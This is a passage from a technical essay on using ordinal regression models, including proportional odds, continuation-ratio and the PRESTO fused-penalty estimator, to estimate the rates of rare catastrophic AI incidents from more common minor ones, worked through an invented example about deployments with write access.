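This assumption is much stronger than "same slope at every boundary" suggests. In the advertising case, where clicks and purchases are both rare, it would mean that clicks on every advertisement lead to purchases equally often. Faletto and Bien themselves object that people may click and then find the product isn't what they expected, so clicks on some advertisements would lead to purchases less often. Runway incursions are another counterexample. Kolomiiets cites an earlier study of about 8,800 of them, in which those caused by air traffic controllers were about three times as likely to be severe as others.

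The result depends on incidents being rare. If a fifth of all uses produced an incident, quadrupling the odds would raise that share to a half, an increase of only 2.5 times, while the rate of rare catastrophes would still quadruple. Incidents might be this common for a chatbot that often gives slightly wrong answers, but the assumption that they are rare suits most records of AI incidents.

We can tell without knowing the exposure that the invented data are incompatible with a constant ratio. There are 1,700 minor incidents for each catastrophe without write access (6,800/4) and 200 with it (1,200/6). The catastrophic counts are small, but the lower levels provide stronger evidence. If the ratios were constant, the share of incidents passing boundary 1 would be the same in both groups and the multiplier there would be 1, but its interval runs from 3.4 to 4.2. The true ratios could be constant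 only if deployments with write access report a far smaller share of their minor incidents.

The incident-only version allows the ratio of minor to severe incidents to vary. To get a rate for each severity level, an analyst estimates the overall incident rate separately and multiplies it by the model's probability for that level. This is valid because, as Ding explains, if the total number of incidents is Poisson and each incident falls independently into a level with fixed probabilities, the counts at the levels are independent Poisson variables. Kolomiiets takes a similar approach to airports, with a negative binomial model for incursions per operation and an ordinal model for their severity. The negative binomial allows more variation than the Poisson.

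Suppose write access doubles the overall rate of incidents per task. In the all-use version, with one slope, every level's rate doubles. In the incident-only version, we multiply 2 by the ratio of each level's new share to its old share. The fitted share at level 1 falls from 85.0% to 59.9%, so the rate of minor incidents rises by a factor of only 1.4. The fitted share at level 4 rises from 0.064% to 0.24%, so the rate of catastrophes rises by a factor of about 7.6. An operator deciding whether to grant write access would draw very different conclusions from the two versions.

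For AI incidents, the incident-only version is usually better and often the only feasible choice. The all-use version requires data on risk factors for uneventful use as well as for incidents, and only an operator with complete logs is likely to have that data.

Even so, the constant ratio reappears near the top of the incident-only scale. Few incidents pass boundary 2, so odds and probabilities are almost equal there, and the same cancellation occurs. Among incidents that reach level 3 or higher, the fitted share that become catastrophic is 4.9% without write access and 5.1% with it. The observed shares are 4% and 6%, but with ten catastrophes the difference is too small to interpret. If write access does make a severe incident more likely to become catastrophic, a model with a single slope will largely miss the effect, and only a model with separate slopes could show it.

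### Continuation-ratio and adjacent-category models

Two other ordinal models use the same right-hand side, a_k + b·x, with different odds on the left. The continuation-ratio model, also known as the sequential model, uses the odds of going further among incidents that have already reached level k. The adjacent-category model compares only neighbouring levels, using the odds of level k + 1 against level k. Their slopes answer different questions, and Mitani, Espin-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Applying survey weights to ordinal regression models for improved inference*, caution against comparing them directly. The running example shows how far apart they can be:

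| Model | Question about write access | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional odds | Does it make an incident more likely to end above level k? | 3.8 (3.4 to 4.2) | 4.2 (3.1 to 5.5) | 6.0 (1.7 to 21) |
| Continuation-ratio | Once an incident reaches level k, does it make going further more likely? | 3.8 (3.4 to 4.2) | 1.6 (1.2 to 2.1) | 1.5 (0.4 to 5.6) |
| Adjacent-category | Does it favour level k + 1 over level k? | 3.6 (3.2 to 4.0) | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.1) | 1.5 (0.4 to 5.6) |

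A constant multiplier is plausible in the first row and clearly wrong in the other two. This is because an incident must pass boundary 1 before it can pass the others, so an effect at the first step carries through to every higher boundary. Write access can therefore raise the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 3.8 while having almost no effect on the last step.

This matters when borrowing information from minor incidents. "The same factors drive every step of escalation" sounds like a statement about continuation ratios. An analyst who read it that way would assume that write access multiplies the odds by 3.8 at each step, so the effects would compound. Applied to the step-by-step odds for deployments without write access, that assumption predicts about 28 catastrophic incidents among the 2,000 deployments with write access, but there were six.

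The continuation-ratio model suits outcomes that develop through stages. Cao and colleagues chose it as their main model because an oat plant has to pass through each growth stage to reach the next. They fitted the proportional odds model as a check, and the effect of sowing depth was stable under both. Some AI incidents also develop in stages, such as an outage that spreads while engineers look for the cause. But an agent that wires a fortune to the wrong account causes a catastrophic loss in one step, and someone assigns the grade afterwards. Severity grades are closer to a scale that could equally well be read from either end. According to *A new specification of generalized linear models for categorical data* (2014), sequential models fit processes that run in one direction, while the other two fit scales of this kind.

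Merging levels 3 and 4 earlier did not change the multipliers at the remaining boundaries. *Item response models for the longitudinal analysis of health-related quality of life* (2016) lists this property among the advantages of the proportional odds model. By contrast, an adjacent-category slope describes a move of one level, so its meaning depends on how finely the scale is divided. This is a real drawback for AI harm because its levels are provisional.

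Readers of a published estimate should check the model's formula as well as its name. Wurm, Rathouz and Hanlon point out in *Regularized Ordinal Regression and the ordinalNet R Package* that some software uses "continuation ratio" for what they call a "stopping ratio", the probability of ending at a level rather than going beyond it. With log-odds, modelling the probability of stopping gives slopes of the opposite sign to modelling the probability of continuing.

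Unlike the proportional odds model, the adjacent-category model keeps the same slope when an incident's chance of entering the data depends only on its severity. Unequal reporting then multiplies the odds of level k + 1 against level k by the same factor in every deployment, which changes only the intercept. In simulations that deliberately sampled some levels more heavily than others, Mitani and colleagues found little or no bias in the adjacent-category slopes, while the proportional odds slopes were generally biased unless the analysis weighted each observation by the inverse of its chance of selection.

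## What minor incidents add to the severe estimate and what they cannot

In the running example, the proportional odds model estimates the effect of write access (the slope) almost entirely at boundary 1 and applies it to catastrophes. But an operator wants the probability of a catastrophe, which also depends on the top intercept, the constant that sets how common catastrophes are overall. Data on minor incidents greatly improve the estimate of the slope but barely improve the estimate of the intercept. Theorems 2.1 to 2.3 of Faletto and Bien explain why the slope estimate improves, and the proof of Theorem 2.3 also shows why the intercept estimate barely does.

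### Regression on the catastrophes alone

Theorem 2.1 concerns ordinary logistic regression at the top boundary. Its bound on the error of a slope, 1/(cπ), came up earlier. It also bounds the error of the estimated probability. If p(x) is the true probability of a catastrophe for an incident with risk factors x, and p̂(x) is the estimate from n incidents, then for large n

n × mean of (p̂(x)/p(x) − 1)² ≥ (1 − π) / (cπ)

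As before, π is the highest value of p(x). The constant c depends only on how the risk factors are distributed, and is about 1.05 in the running example. If the observed shares are the true ones, π is 0.3% and the right-hand side is 317. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a relative error of at least 18%.

The actual error is much larger, about 1/√6 (41%) for incidents with write access and 1/√4 (50%) for the others. The bound is loose, but it scales correctly with rarity. If catastrophes become ten times rarer, an analyst needs ten times as many reports for the same precision. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) reaches the same conclusion by proving that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rare events, however large the whole data set is.

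### What it is worth to know the slopes

If we knew the true slope for write access, we would have to estimate only the intercept. By Theorem 2.2, the estimated probability would then have a smaller large-sample error at every x except possibly one, where the error could be the same. In the example, that exception is x = 0.6, a weighted average of the risk factor. Since x is always 0 or 1, the error would be smaller for deployments both with and without write access.

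Knowing the slope reduces the error because the regression can use all ten catastrophes to estimate a single number, instead of splitting them into groups of six and four. The relative error is then 1/√10, or 32%, for both kinds of deployment.

The theorem also gives a minimum gain for the intercept. Let V be n times the mean squared error of the intercept when the slopes are unknown, and V* the same quantity when they are known. Then

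(V − V*) / V*² ≥ 4m²(1 − m)² × |mean of x|² / c

where m is the smallest probability of either outcome in any deployment, here 0.05%. This guarantee is almost worthless for rare events. In the example, V is about 2,500 and V* about 1,000, a difference of 1,500, while the formula promises a difference of only 0.04. Faletto and Bien note that the bound vanishes as the rare outcome does, because the intercept is then hard to estimate whether or not the slopes are known.

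### Learning the slopes from common incidents

Nobody will tell us the true slopes, but the proportional odds model can estimate them where data are plentiful. Theorem 2.3 covers a scale with three levels. It requires the probabilities of levels 1 and 2 to lie within some distance D of one half for every combination of risk factors, with D less than one half. It also requires the top level to be rare enough. Under those conditions there is a constant C such that, for large n,

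n × mean squared error of a slope ≤ C

and C stays the same however rare the top level becomes. Logistic regression has no such ceiling.

"Rare enough" means that the highest probability of the top level is no more than the smaller of two quantities:

½(½ − D)(½ + D) and λ / (3M²(M + 2))

M is the greatest length of the vector x. λ comes from the model's information matrix and measures how much information the data contain about the slopes. In the running example, we can merge levels 2 and 3, leaving minor, intermediate and catastrophic. Then D is 0.35, M is 1 and λ is 0.0176, so the two limits are 6.4% and 0.20%. The fitted probability of a catastrophe with write access is 0.24%, which is slightly above the second limit, so the example narrowly fails the test.

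Failing the theorem's condition does no harm here, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The common slope still has a standard error of 0.055, as calculated earlier. Real data with several risk factors will usually miss the condition by more. In one set of simulations with ten risk factors, Faletto and Bien found that the second limit was violated in every data set where the top level's maximum probability was one in 100,000, and satisfied in every one where it was one in a million or less. Few collections of AI incidents are large enough to contain even one event that rare. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why the method works, and an analyst should judge precision from the standard errors.

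The theorem also assumes that the slopes are equal at every boundary. If they differ, the model may precisely estimate the wrong slope, and a bound on random error does not limit the resulting bias. A separate theorem in the same paper shows that PRESTO can recover differing slopes, given enough data.

### Whether AI incident data are balanced enough

For a single risk factor, the precision of the slope at a boundary depends mainly on how many incidents are on the smaller side. Boundary 1 of the invented data splits the incidents 80:20, but the smaller side still has 2,000, which is plenty. A 99:1 split would also be fine in a data set of 200,000, because the smaller side would have the same number.

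By this standard, real collections vary widely:

- **Financial harm.** In the MIT export that Giudici and colleagues analysed, the split at the lowest boundary is much as in the example, with at most 332 incidents on the scarcer side. If a risk factor were distributed like write access, the standard error of its slope would be about 0.13, which is still useful.
- **Environmental harm.** Giudici and colleagues find that direct ratings for environmental damage lean towards the upper levels less than those for any other type of harm. A boundary that almost no incident passes offers hardly anything to borrow.
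- **Autonomous vehicles.** The ratings in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* are almost evenly split between negligible and minor, but there are only 75 incidents. Even for a risk factor present in half of them, the standard error would be nearly 0.5, and the 95% interval would run from two-fifths of the estimated multiplier to two and a half times it.

An analyst could improve the balance by adding potential harms, or hazards, as a new lowest level. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, a split of 63:37. The lowest boundary usually has the most data, so its slope would be the best estimated. But that slope would describe what separates a hazard from an actual harm, which may have little to do with what turns a severe loss into a catastrophic one.

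### The overall share still comes from the severe incidents

When a computer fits the model, only incidents at the top two levels enter the equation for the top intercept. Catastrophes are so rare that the equation for the running example is nearly

10 = 190 × r

where r is the fitted ratio of catastrophic to severe incidents. The intercept therefore settles where r is about 5%, whatever happens at level 1. Minor incidents affect the fitted number of catastrophes only indirectly, through the slope and the lower intercepts. The fitted counts without and with write access were 5.1 and 4.9, which add up to the ten observed. If another 72,000 minor reports arrived, with no more catastrophes, the fitted total would still be about ten.

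The proof of Theorem 2.3 gives the corresponding limit on precision. The information each incident adds about the top intercept is at most slightly more than the highest probability of the top level. A thousand incidents, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, therefore provide about as much information as one catastrophe. MIT's data include ten incidents at the top level for direct financial harm, so any model with a free top intercept would estimate their overall share with a relative error of at least roughly 32%.

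What the minor incidents do is divide the ten catastrophes more reliably between the two kinds of deployment:

| | Direct share | 95% interval | Share with common slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without write access | 0.050% | 0.014% to 0.13% | 0.064% | 0.031% to 0.12% |
| With write access | 0.30% | 0.11% to 0.65% | 0.24% | 0.12% to 0.45% |

The common-slope intervals use the gamma limits for a count of ten and leave out the error in the slope, which is negligible compared with the error in the count. They are narrower than the direct intervals, but their upper limits are still nearly four times their lower limits.

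### Forecasting after a change in deployment

The slope matters most when the mix of deployments changes. Suppose operators grant write access more widely, and its share of reports rises from 20% to 60%. Of the next 10,000 reports, 4,000 would come from deployments without write access and 6,000 from deployments with it. Each method then gives an expected number of catastrophes:

- Direct shares: 4,000 × 0.05% + 6,000 × 0.30% = 2 + 18 = 20
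- Common slope: 4,000 × 0.064% + 6,000 × 0.24% = 2.6 + 14.6, or about 17

The relative error of the direct forecast is √(2²/4 + 18²/6)/20, or 37%. The common-slope forecast has a relative error of 32%, nearly all of it from the intercept. Using the thousands of minor incidents therefore improves the forecast about as much as adding four more catastrophes to the data would.

The gain is this modest because the slope contributes less uncertainty than the original total does. If we hold the original total at ten and vary the multiplier for write access over its direct interval, from 1.7 to 21, the forecast ranges from 12 to 26. If we fix the multiplier at 3.8 and vary the original total from 4.8 to 18.4, the forecast ranges from 8 to 32.

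This gain comes with the risk that the common slope is wrong. The direct data are compatible with a true multiplier of 15 at boundary 3, which would make the correct forecast about 25. The model's forecast of 17 would then be about 30% too low. That error would be as large as the random error, and more minor reports would not reduce it. With one risk factor and ten catastrophes, an analyst could reasonably prefer the direct count.

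### Why more risk factors increase the gain

Additional risk factors make the direct approach much worse. For a logistic regression with q slopes and N catastrophes, the average squared relative error of the estimated probabilities is about (q + 1)/N, if we weight each deployment by its expected number of catastrophes. With N = 10, this gives the following typical errors:

| Slopes to estimate | Regression on catastrophes alone | Common slopes |
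|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 32% |
| 4 | 71% | 32% |
| 9 | 100% | 33% |

The common-slope column barely changes because the 2,000 incidents beyond boundary 1 are enough to estimate nine slopes about as well as one. These figures assume that each risk factor is about as well spread across incidents as write access is.

The direct figures are, if anything, optimistic, because the formula assumes a large sample and ten catastrophes are a small one. The rule of thumb of ten events per slope may also be too lenient. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) cites figures of up to 20, or up to 50 if the analyst also uses the data to choose the variables. The same paper describes a bias that makes predicted probabilities too low on average, which is worse for a safety estimate than making them too high. This bias grows as a model gains parameters for the same number of events.

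Each additional risk factor also requires assuming that its effect carries over from minor incidents to catastrophes. Nine common slopes require nine such assumptions, and ten catastrophes are far too few to check them one by one. Borrowing from minor incidents therefore improves precision most when its assumptions are hardest to test with the data.

### When a severe level has no incidents

If all ten catastrophes on record had involved write access, the direct estimate of its slope at boundary 3 would be infinite. Software output can be misleading in such cases, as *Improved estimation in cumulative link models* (Kosmidis, 2012) shows with data on wine. Judges rated the wines' bitterness on a five-level scale, and no wine from grapes crushed cold received the top rating. A model with a separate temperature slope at each boundary gave a top slope of 26.55 with a standard error of 193,126,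 although the software reported that the fit had converged. The ratio of the slope to its standard error is practically zero, so a careless reader would conclude that temperature had no effect. A common slope avoids this problem because the data at the lower boundaries keep its estimate finite.

If no deployment has had a catastrophe, the best-fitting top intercept is minus infinity and the fitted probability of a catastrophe is zero, even with a common slope. According to *Median bias reduction in cumulative link models* (2020), merging an empty level with its neighbour leaves the estimated slopes unchanged. The model can therefore still estimate the multiplier for write access at 3.8, but applying it leaves the fitted probability of a catastrophe at zero.

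Kosmidis proposes a correction that keeps the estimates finite. In the simplest case, with no risk factors, it amounts to adding half an incident to the lowest severity level and half to the highest. For 10,000 reports without a catastrophe, the estimated share of catastrophes is then 0.005%. This is a sensible way to stop the software from failing, but the formula adds the same half incident for a chatbot that recommends films as for an agent that controls a power station.

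Minor incidents can still tighten an upper bound. By the 3/N rule, 2,000 reports with write access and no catastrophe are compatible with a true catastrophe share of up to 0.15%. If we assume the common multiplier of 3.8, the other 8,000 reports also count as evidence. The upper bound is then three expected catastrophes across all 10,000 reports. Dividing these between the two groups according to the multiplier gives a limit of 0.073% with write access, about half the earlier one. This assumes that the multiplier also holds at the threshold for catastrophe, which no incident has ever crossed.

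### Estimating a level nobody has observed

Suppose a regulator asks about a fifth level, worse than any of the ten catastrophes on record. The data can give an upper bound on its rate, but a best estimate requires an assumption from outside the data. An analyst can produce such an estimate in at least three ways.

We can estimate the rate of level 5 incidents by assuming that the severity thresholds are evenly spaced. On the hidden severity scale, the fitted thresholds for the three boundaries are 1.74, 4.32 and 7.35, so the gaps are 2.6 and 3.0. Repeating the gap of 3.0 to reach level 5 predicts 0.5 incidents per 10,000 reports. To test the assumption, we can pretend that nobody had seen level 4 and repeat the gap of 2.6, which predicts about 16 catastrophes, fairly close to the actual ten. But people choose where one severity level ends and the next begins, and they have no particular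 reason to space the boundaries evenly on this scale. If the last gap were one unit wider, the level 5 estimate would fall by a factor of 2.7.

If the data include actual losses, an analyst can assume a tail distribution, fit it to the largest losses and extend it. Suppose that severe incidents cost more than $1 million and catastrophic ones more than $100 million. Then 200 incidents exceeded the lower figure and ten exceeded the higher one, a twentyfold drop. Under a power law, every further hundredfold increase in loss brings the same drop, so we would expect 0.5 incidents per 10,000 above $10 billion. Under a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, the drop becomes steeper as losses grow, and we would expect 0.18. Both curves match both counts exactly, so the analyst has to choose between them using some understanding of how losses grow and what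 might stop them.

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values for the share of incidents at level 5, and updates it with the data. Two analysts might both start with an average of one in 1,000, but one gives this prior the weight of 1,000 earlier reports containing one level 5 incident, and the other gives it the weight of 100 reports containing a tenth of one. After 10,000 reports with none at level 5, the first analyst's estimate is 1/11,000, or 0.9 per 10,000, and the second's is 0.1/10,100, or 0.1 per 10,000. The ninefold difference comes entirely from how confident they were at the start. More minor reports would lower both estimates but would not show which analyst had chosen the better prior.

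## Letting risk factors differ by severity with a fused penalty

If the true multiplier for write access at boundary 3 is 15, a model with one common slope forecasts about 30% too few catastrophes, and more minor reports won't correct it. The obvious remedy is to give each boundary its own slopes:

log-odds of passing boundary k = a_k + b_k·x

Without a penalty, the slopes at boundary 3 would again depend mainly on the ten catastrophes. PRESTO, Faletto and Bien's estimator, therefore uses a fused penalty to pull each risk factor's slope at one boundary towards its slope at the next.

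### The PRESTO objective

PRESTO chooses the intercepts and slopes that minimise

−(1/n) Σ_i log P(Y_i = y_i) + λ × ( Σ_j |b_j,1| + Σ_j Σ_k |b_j,k − b_j,k−1| )

Here i runs over the n incidents, j over the risk factors, and k from 2 to K − 1. The level at which incident i ended is y_i, and b_j,k is the slope of risk factor j at boundary k. The probability of each level comes from subtraction, as in the proportional odds model, except that the two terms now have different slopes:

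P(Y_i = k) = F(a_(k−1) + b_(k−1)·x_i) − F(a_k + b_k·x_i), where F(t) = e^t / (1 + e^t)

Faletto and Bien's opposite sign convention makes no difference to the penalty.

The first part of the objective is the average negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly the model fits. An incident adds 0.51 to the sum being averaged if the model gave its severity level a probability of 60%, and 6.0 if the probability was 0.24%.

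The rest is the penalty. Its first sum pulls the slopes at boundary 1 towards zero, and its second pulls neighbouring slopes towards each other. In the running example, the two sums total 1.33 + 0.10 + 0.36 = 1.79 for the separate slopes of 1.33, 1.43 and 1.79, but would total only 1.33 for three equal slopes of 1.33. The analyst sets λ, which determines how much weight these sums get relative to the fit.

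When λ is zero, each risk factor has a separate, unrestrained slope at each severity boundary. As λ grows, neighbouring slopes merge until each risk factor has a single slope, and the fit is then a slightly shrunken proportional odds model. If λ keeps growing, these common slopes shrink to zero, and the model gives every deployment the same probabilities. Setting λ very high therefore doesn't produce a proportional odds fit, because it removes the effects of the risk factors altogether.

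Absolute values in the penalty can make neighbouring slopes exactly equal. The penalty on a difference grows in proportion to its size, even when the difference is tiny, so a difference stays in the model only if it improves the fit by more than λ per unit. This suits data in which most differences are zero. Faletto and Bien express that assumption through the hidden severity score. The score that matters at boundary k is the score at boundary k − 1 plus an adjustment involving only a few risk factors. For instance, human review might have the same slope at every boundary, while write access has a larger one at boundary 3 because it lets a system delete its own backups.

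### How the slopes fuse in the running example

A simplified calculation shows what the penalty does to the invented data. Suppose the three separate slope estimates are independent and normally distributed. Multiplying the objective by n then gives, apart from a constant,

Σ_k (b_k − e_k)² / (2s_k²) + nλ × ( |b_1| + |b_2 − b_1| + |b_3 − b_2| )

where the separate estimates e_k are 1.329, 1.425 and 1.794 and their standard errors s_k are 0.055, 0.144 and 0.646. The precisions 1/s_k² are about 326, 48 and 2.4.

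The slopes are positive and rise with severity, so the penalty adds up to b_3 and at first lowers only the top slope. That slope falls to 1.794 − nλ/2.4 and meets the middle slope when nλ = 2.4 × (1.794 − 1.425), or about 0.9. The upper two slopes then move together. Their weighted average is 1.442 and their combined precision is about 51, so they meet the lowest slope when nλ = 51 × (1.442 − 1.329), or about 5.8.

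| nλ | Multiplier at boundary 1 | Multiplier at boundary 2 | Multiplier at boundary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 5.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The estimates are not independent, because every catastrophe also passes the lower boundaries. Accounting for this overlap changes the two fusion points only slightly, to 0.93 and 5.2.

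The gap between the top two slopes is nearly four times the gap between the lower two, but it closes at less than a sixth of the penalty needed to close the lower gap. The penalty needed to close a gap depends on the gap's size multiplied by the precision of the estimates, and the precision at boundary 3 is very low. The penalty therefore fuses slopes first where data are thin, so their fusion is not evidence that the true slopes are equal.

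For a 0-or-1 risk factor, we can read nλ as a number of incidents. The data's pull on a slope is the number of incidents with the risk factor that passed the boundary, minus the number the model predicts. If the multiplier of 4.2 from boundary 2 also held at boundary 3, about 5.1 of the ten catastrophes would have involved write access. Six did, which is 0.9 more than predicted, so any nλ above 0.9 fuses the two slopes.

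If the true multiplier at boundary 3 were 15, we would expect 7.9 of the ten catastrophes to involve write access. The surplus would be 2.8, and an nλ of 3 would still make the multiplier equal to the one at boundary 2. Even if all ten had involved write access, the surplus would be only 4.9. The unpenalised slope would then be infinite, but PRESTO would give a multiplier of 16 at nλ = 2, and the same multiplier as at boundary 2 at any nλ above 4.9. The penalty prevents absurd estimates, but a strong one also prevents the catastrophes from affecting the top slope separately.

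### Fitting the model

The size of a slope depends on the units of its risk factor. If an analyst records a model's age in days instead of years, the slope for age is 365 times smaller and the penalty hardly affects it. Wurm and colleagues note that analysts typically divide each risk factor by its standard deviation first. Dividing write access by its standard deviation of 0.4 raises the fusion points from 0.9 and 5.8 to 2.2 and 14.

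Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the penalty uneven across risk factors. A risk factor present in 1% of incidents has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the penalty on a given difference in its log-odds is only a quarter of the penalty on the same difference for write access. To penalize the two equally, an analyst could leave 0-or-1 factors unscaled.

Faletto and Bien fit PRESTO with a modified version of Wurm and colleagues' R package, ordinalNet, which already handles penalties on the absolute size of coefficients. They replace the slopes with new coefficients, which are the slope at boundary 1 and the change in slope at each later boundary. In the running example these are 1.33, 0.10 and 0.37, and the slope at any boundary is the sum of the coefficients up to that boundary. The fused penalty on the slopes is then a penalty on the absolute size of the new coefficients, and the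 change to ordinalNet takes only a few lines of code.

The algorithm approximates the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the current estimates, then improves one coefficient at a time. Each update has the form

new value = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0) / w

where z/w is the best value without a penalty and w measures how much information the data hold about the coefficient. If |z| is no larger than λ, the coefficient becomes exactly zero, and two neighbouring slopes are equal. The algorithm cycles through the coefficients until the objective stops improving, then updates the quadratic approximation and repeats the process.

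This method is convenient but can be slow. The coefficient for boundary 1 also contributes to every later slope, so the transformed risk factors are highly correlated, and each update to a single coefficient makes little progress. Faletto and Bien don't recommend it as the best way to fit PRESTO in practice and point to faster algorithms for similar problems.

PRESTO also does not provide standard errors. Faletto and Bien suggest extending existing methods for fused penalties to supply them, but leave this to future work. An analyst might instead use the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled data sets. With an nλ of 4, however, the top slope would fuse with its neighbour in nearly every resample. The interval would then mostly reflect the data at boundary 2 and would be far too narrow if the true slopes differ.

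### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Faletto and Bien choose λ by five-fold cross-validation. They divide the data at random into five parts, fit the model to four and predict the fifth, and repeat this until they have predicted each part once. They test 20 values of λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, with the smallest equal to 1% of the largest. They pick the value with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. They could not use the log-likelihood because some values of λ produced negative probabilities, whose logarithms are undefined.

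The range of candidate λ values can prevent the top slope from differing from the one below it. In ordinalNet, the largest candidate is the smallest λ at which every penalised coefficient is zero, including the slopes at boundary 1. For the running example, this is an nλ of about 400, so the smallest candidate is about 4, and the two slopes would be equal at all 20 values. Faletto and Bien describe their largest candidate as the smallest λ at which all the differences are zero. If the slopes at boundary 1 can still be nonzero there, nλ ranges from 5.8 down to 0.06, and 12 of the 20 candidates let the top slope differ. An analyst should check which rule the software follows.

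With ten catastrophes, each of the five parts also contains only two on average. If the division is purely random, there is a 48% chance that at least one part contains none. Placing exactly two in each part avoids that, but two catastrophes are still a very weak test of a predicted probability.

Using the Brier score adds to the problem, because it changes very little when a model misestimates the small probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the direct shares of 0.30% and 0.05% are true and a model with a common slope predicts 0.24% and 0.064%. Its expected score for catastrophes is worse by only about 0.00000009. Even across all 10,000 incidents, chance variation in which ones become catastrophic affects the comparison by more than three times that amount. The score for passing boundary 1 is about 0.15, so cross-validation will choose λ almost entirely by how well the model predicts the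 common levels. Faletto and Bien avoid the Brier score when they evaluate their final estimates on real data because it is known to perform poorly when one outcome is rare, and the same objection applies to using it to choose λ.

The choice of λ makes little difference to the forecast in the running example. For wider write access, the earlier forecasts were 20 catastrophes with separate slopes and 17 with a common one. Intermediate values of λ give forecasts between these, and the whole range is smaller than the 32% random error. With nine risk factors, the forecasts could differ much more. An analyst should then report results for several values of λ, because cross-validation is not a reliable way to choose among them.

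### When boundaries cross

Separate slopes can also produce impossible predictions. The probability of passing boundary 3 can never exceed the probability of passing boundary 2, and a model with a common slope satisfies this constraint for every deployment. When the slopes differ, the log-odds for the two boundaries change at different rates and may cross.

In the running example, the log-odds without write access are −4.37 at boundary 2 and −7.60 at boundary 3, a gap of 3.23. Write access reduces that gap by only 0.37, so the boundaries do not cross. But suppose a model has nine risk factors, each with a slope of 0.20 at boundary 2 and 0.57 at boundary 3. A deployment with all nine would have a 7.1% probability of ending at level 3 or higher and a 7.8% probability of ending at level 4, so its probability of ending at exactly level 3 would be −0.7%. The slope of write access at boundary 3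 has a standard error of 0.65, so a difference of 0.37 between slopes could easily arise by chance.

Crossing boundaries also cause problems during fitting. Faletto and Bien note that the objective is strictly convex, and so has no second minimum, only if the boundaries do not cross for any incident in the data. When the search leaves the region of valid probabilities, ordinalNet stops and fits no smaller values of λ.

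Wurm and colleagues also found that crossing can lead cross-validation to choose too strong a penalty. They predicted three stages of liver disease in 56 people from measurements on 46 genes. A model with separate slopes and no pull towards equality misclassified 37% of the people held out for testing, against 9% for a model with common slopes. Small penalties tended to produce impossible probabilities for people outside the fitted data, so cross-validation chose penalties strong enough that the model used little or no genetic information.

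An analyst can forbid crossing for every incident in the data, but a new deployment with an unusual combination of risk factors may still get a negative probability. Forbidding crossing for every possible deployment is harder, because the analyst may not know what combinations will occur. A larger λ makes crossing less likely by bringing the slopes closer together. Before using the model on a planned deployment, an operator should check that none of its level probabilities is negative.

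Another way to avoid negative probabilities is to switch to a continuation-ratio model. Any set of slopes gives valid probabilities in this model, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive steps instead of subtracting cumulative probabilities. But a fused penalty would then pull the step effects together, which is a serious drawback. In the running example the step multipliers are 3.8, 1.6 and 1.5, so the penalty would pull the last two towards the first, even though the first is much larger.

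### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Faletto and Bien's Theorem 3.1 gives conditions under which PRESTO is consistent, meaning that its slopes come arbitrarily close to the true ones as the data grow. The number of severity levels stays fixed at three or more. The number of risk factors p may increase with the number of incidents n, but no faster than a power of n below one. The penalty must follow

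λ = C × log(p(K − 1)) / n

for some positive constant C, which the theorem does not specify. The other main conditions are:

- Incidents are independent, and the risk factors have bounded values.
- Within each severity level, no risk factor is an exact or nearly exact combination of the others.
- The separate-slopes model is correct, and only a fixed number of the slopes at boundary 1 and the later differences are not zero.
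- The intercepts and slopes are bounded, and the boundaries do not cross for any possible deployment, even if the slopes change slightly.

PRESTO can eventually detect a real difference because the formula for λ makes nλ grow only with the logarithm of the number of slopes, while the pull of the data grows in proportion to n. With ten times as many incidents in the same proportions, the surplus at boundary 3 would be 9 instead of 0.9, and a penalty that once fused the top slope might no longer do so. But the larger dataset would have to include ten times as many catastrophes. If the new reports were all minor, the surplus would stay at about 0.9.

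Theorem 3.1 is therefore weaker than Theorem 2.3, which bounds the error of a common slope no matter how rare the top level is. The proof of Theorem 3.1 requires enough incidents at every level. In one step, n times the probability of the rarest level must exceed a constant multiple of the number of risk factors. In the running example, that product is only 10,000 × 0.05%, or 5.

Ten catastrophes are also too few to check the condition that most differences are zero. That condition may matter less than the theorem suggests, since PRESTO still did better than its rivals in simulations where every difference was nonzero. Independence is also doubtful if many incidents come from the same few deployments.

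### Other ways to let slopes vary

Statisticians have several other ways to relax the proportional odds assumption, and they differ in what they allow to vary:

| Method | What may vary | Can slopes be exactly equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial proportional odds | All slopes of the risk factors the analyst selects | Yes, for the other factors |
| Fused penalty (PRESTO) | Any slope, relative to its neighbour | Yes, at any pair of neighbouring boundaries |
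| Squared differences | Every slope | No |
| Group penalty | All slopes of a factor, or none | Yes, for whole factors |
| Semi-parallel model | Any slope, relative to a shared value | Yes, at any boundary |
| Normal priors on departures | Every slope | No |

The partial proportional odds model is the oldest of these and the easiest to explain. An analyst with good reason to think that only write access has a different effect on catastrophes than on lesser incidents can give write access three slopes and every other factor one. Without such a reason, there are quickly too many possible models to compare as factors are added. Pößnecker and Tutz (2016) point out in *A General Framework for the Selection of Effect Type in Ordinal Regression* that p risk factors, each with either one slope or several, allow 2^p models, or 1,024 for ten factors. If each factor may also have no effect, there are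 3^p, or 59,049.

A penalty on squared differences avoids this choice. Tutz and Gertheiss (2016), in *Regularized regression for categorical data*, recommend it when effects probably change little from one boundary to the next. It shrinks large differences strongly and small ones weakly, and never makes them exactly zero. In the running example, a total penalty of about 1.2 would halve the gap between the top two slopes, but it would take about 24 to halve the gap between the lower two. This penalty also acts most strongly where data are thin, but the catastrophes always keep some influence on the top slope. In Faletto and Bien's simulations, a version of PRESTO with squared differences did only slightly worse than the original. For ten catastrophes, the squared penalty seems at least as sensible as PRESTO's original one.

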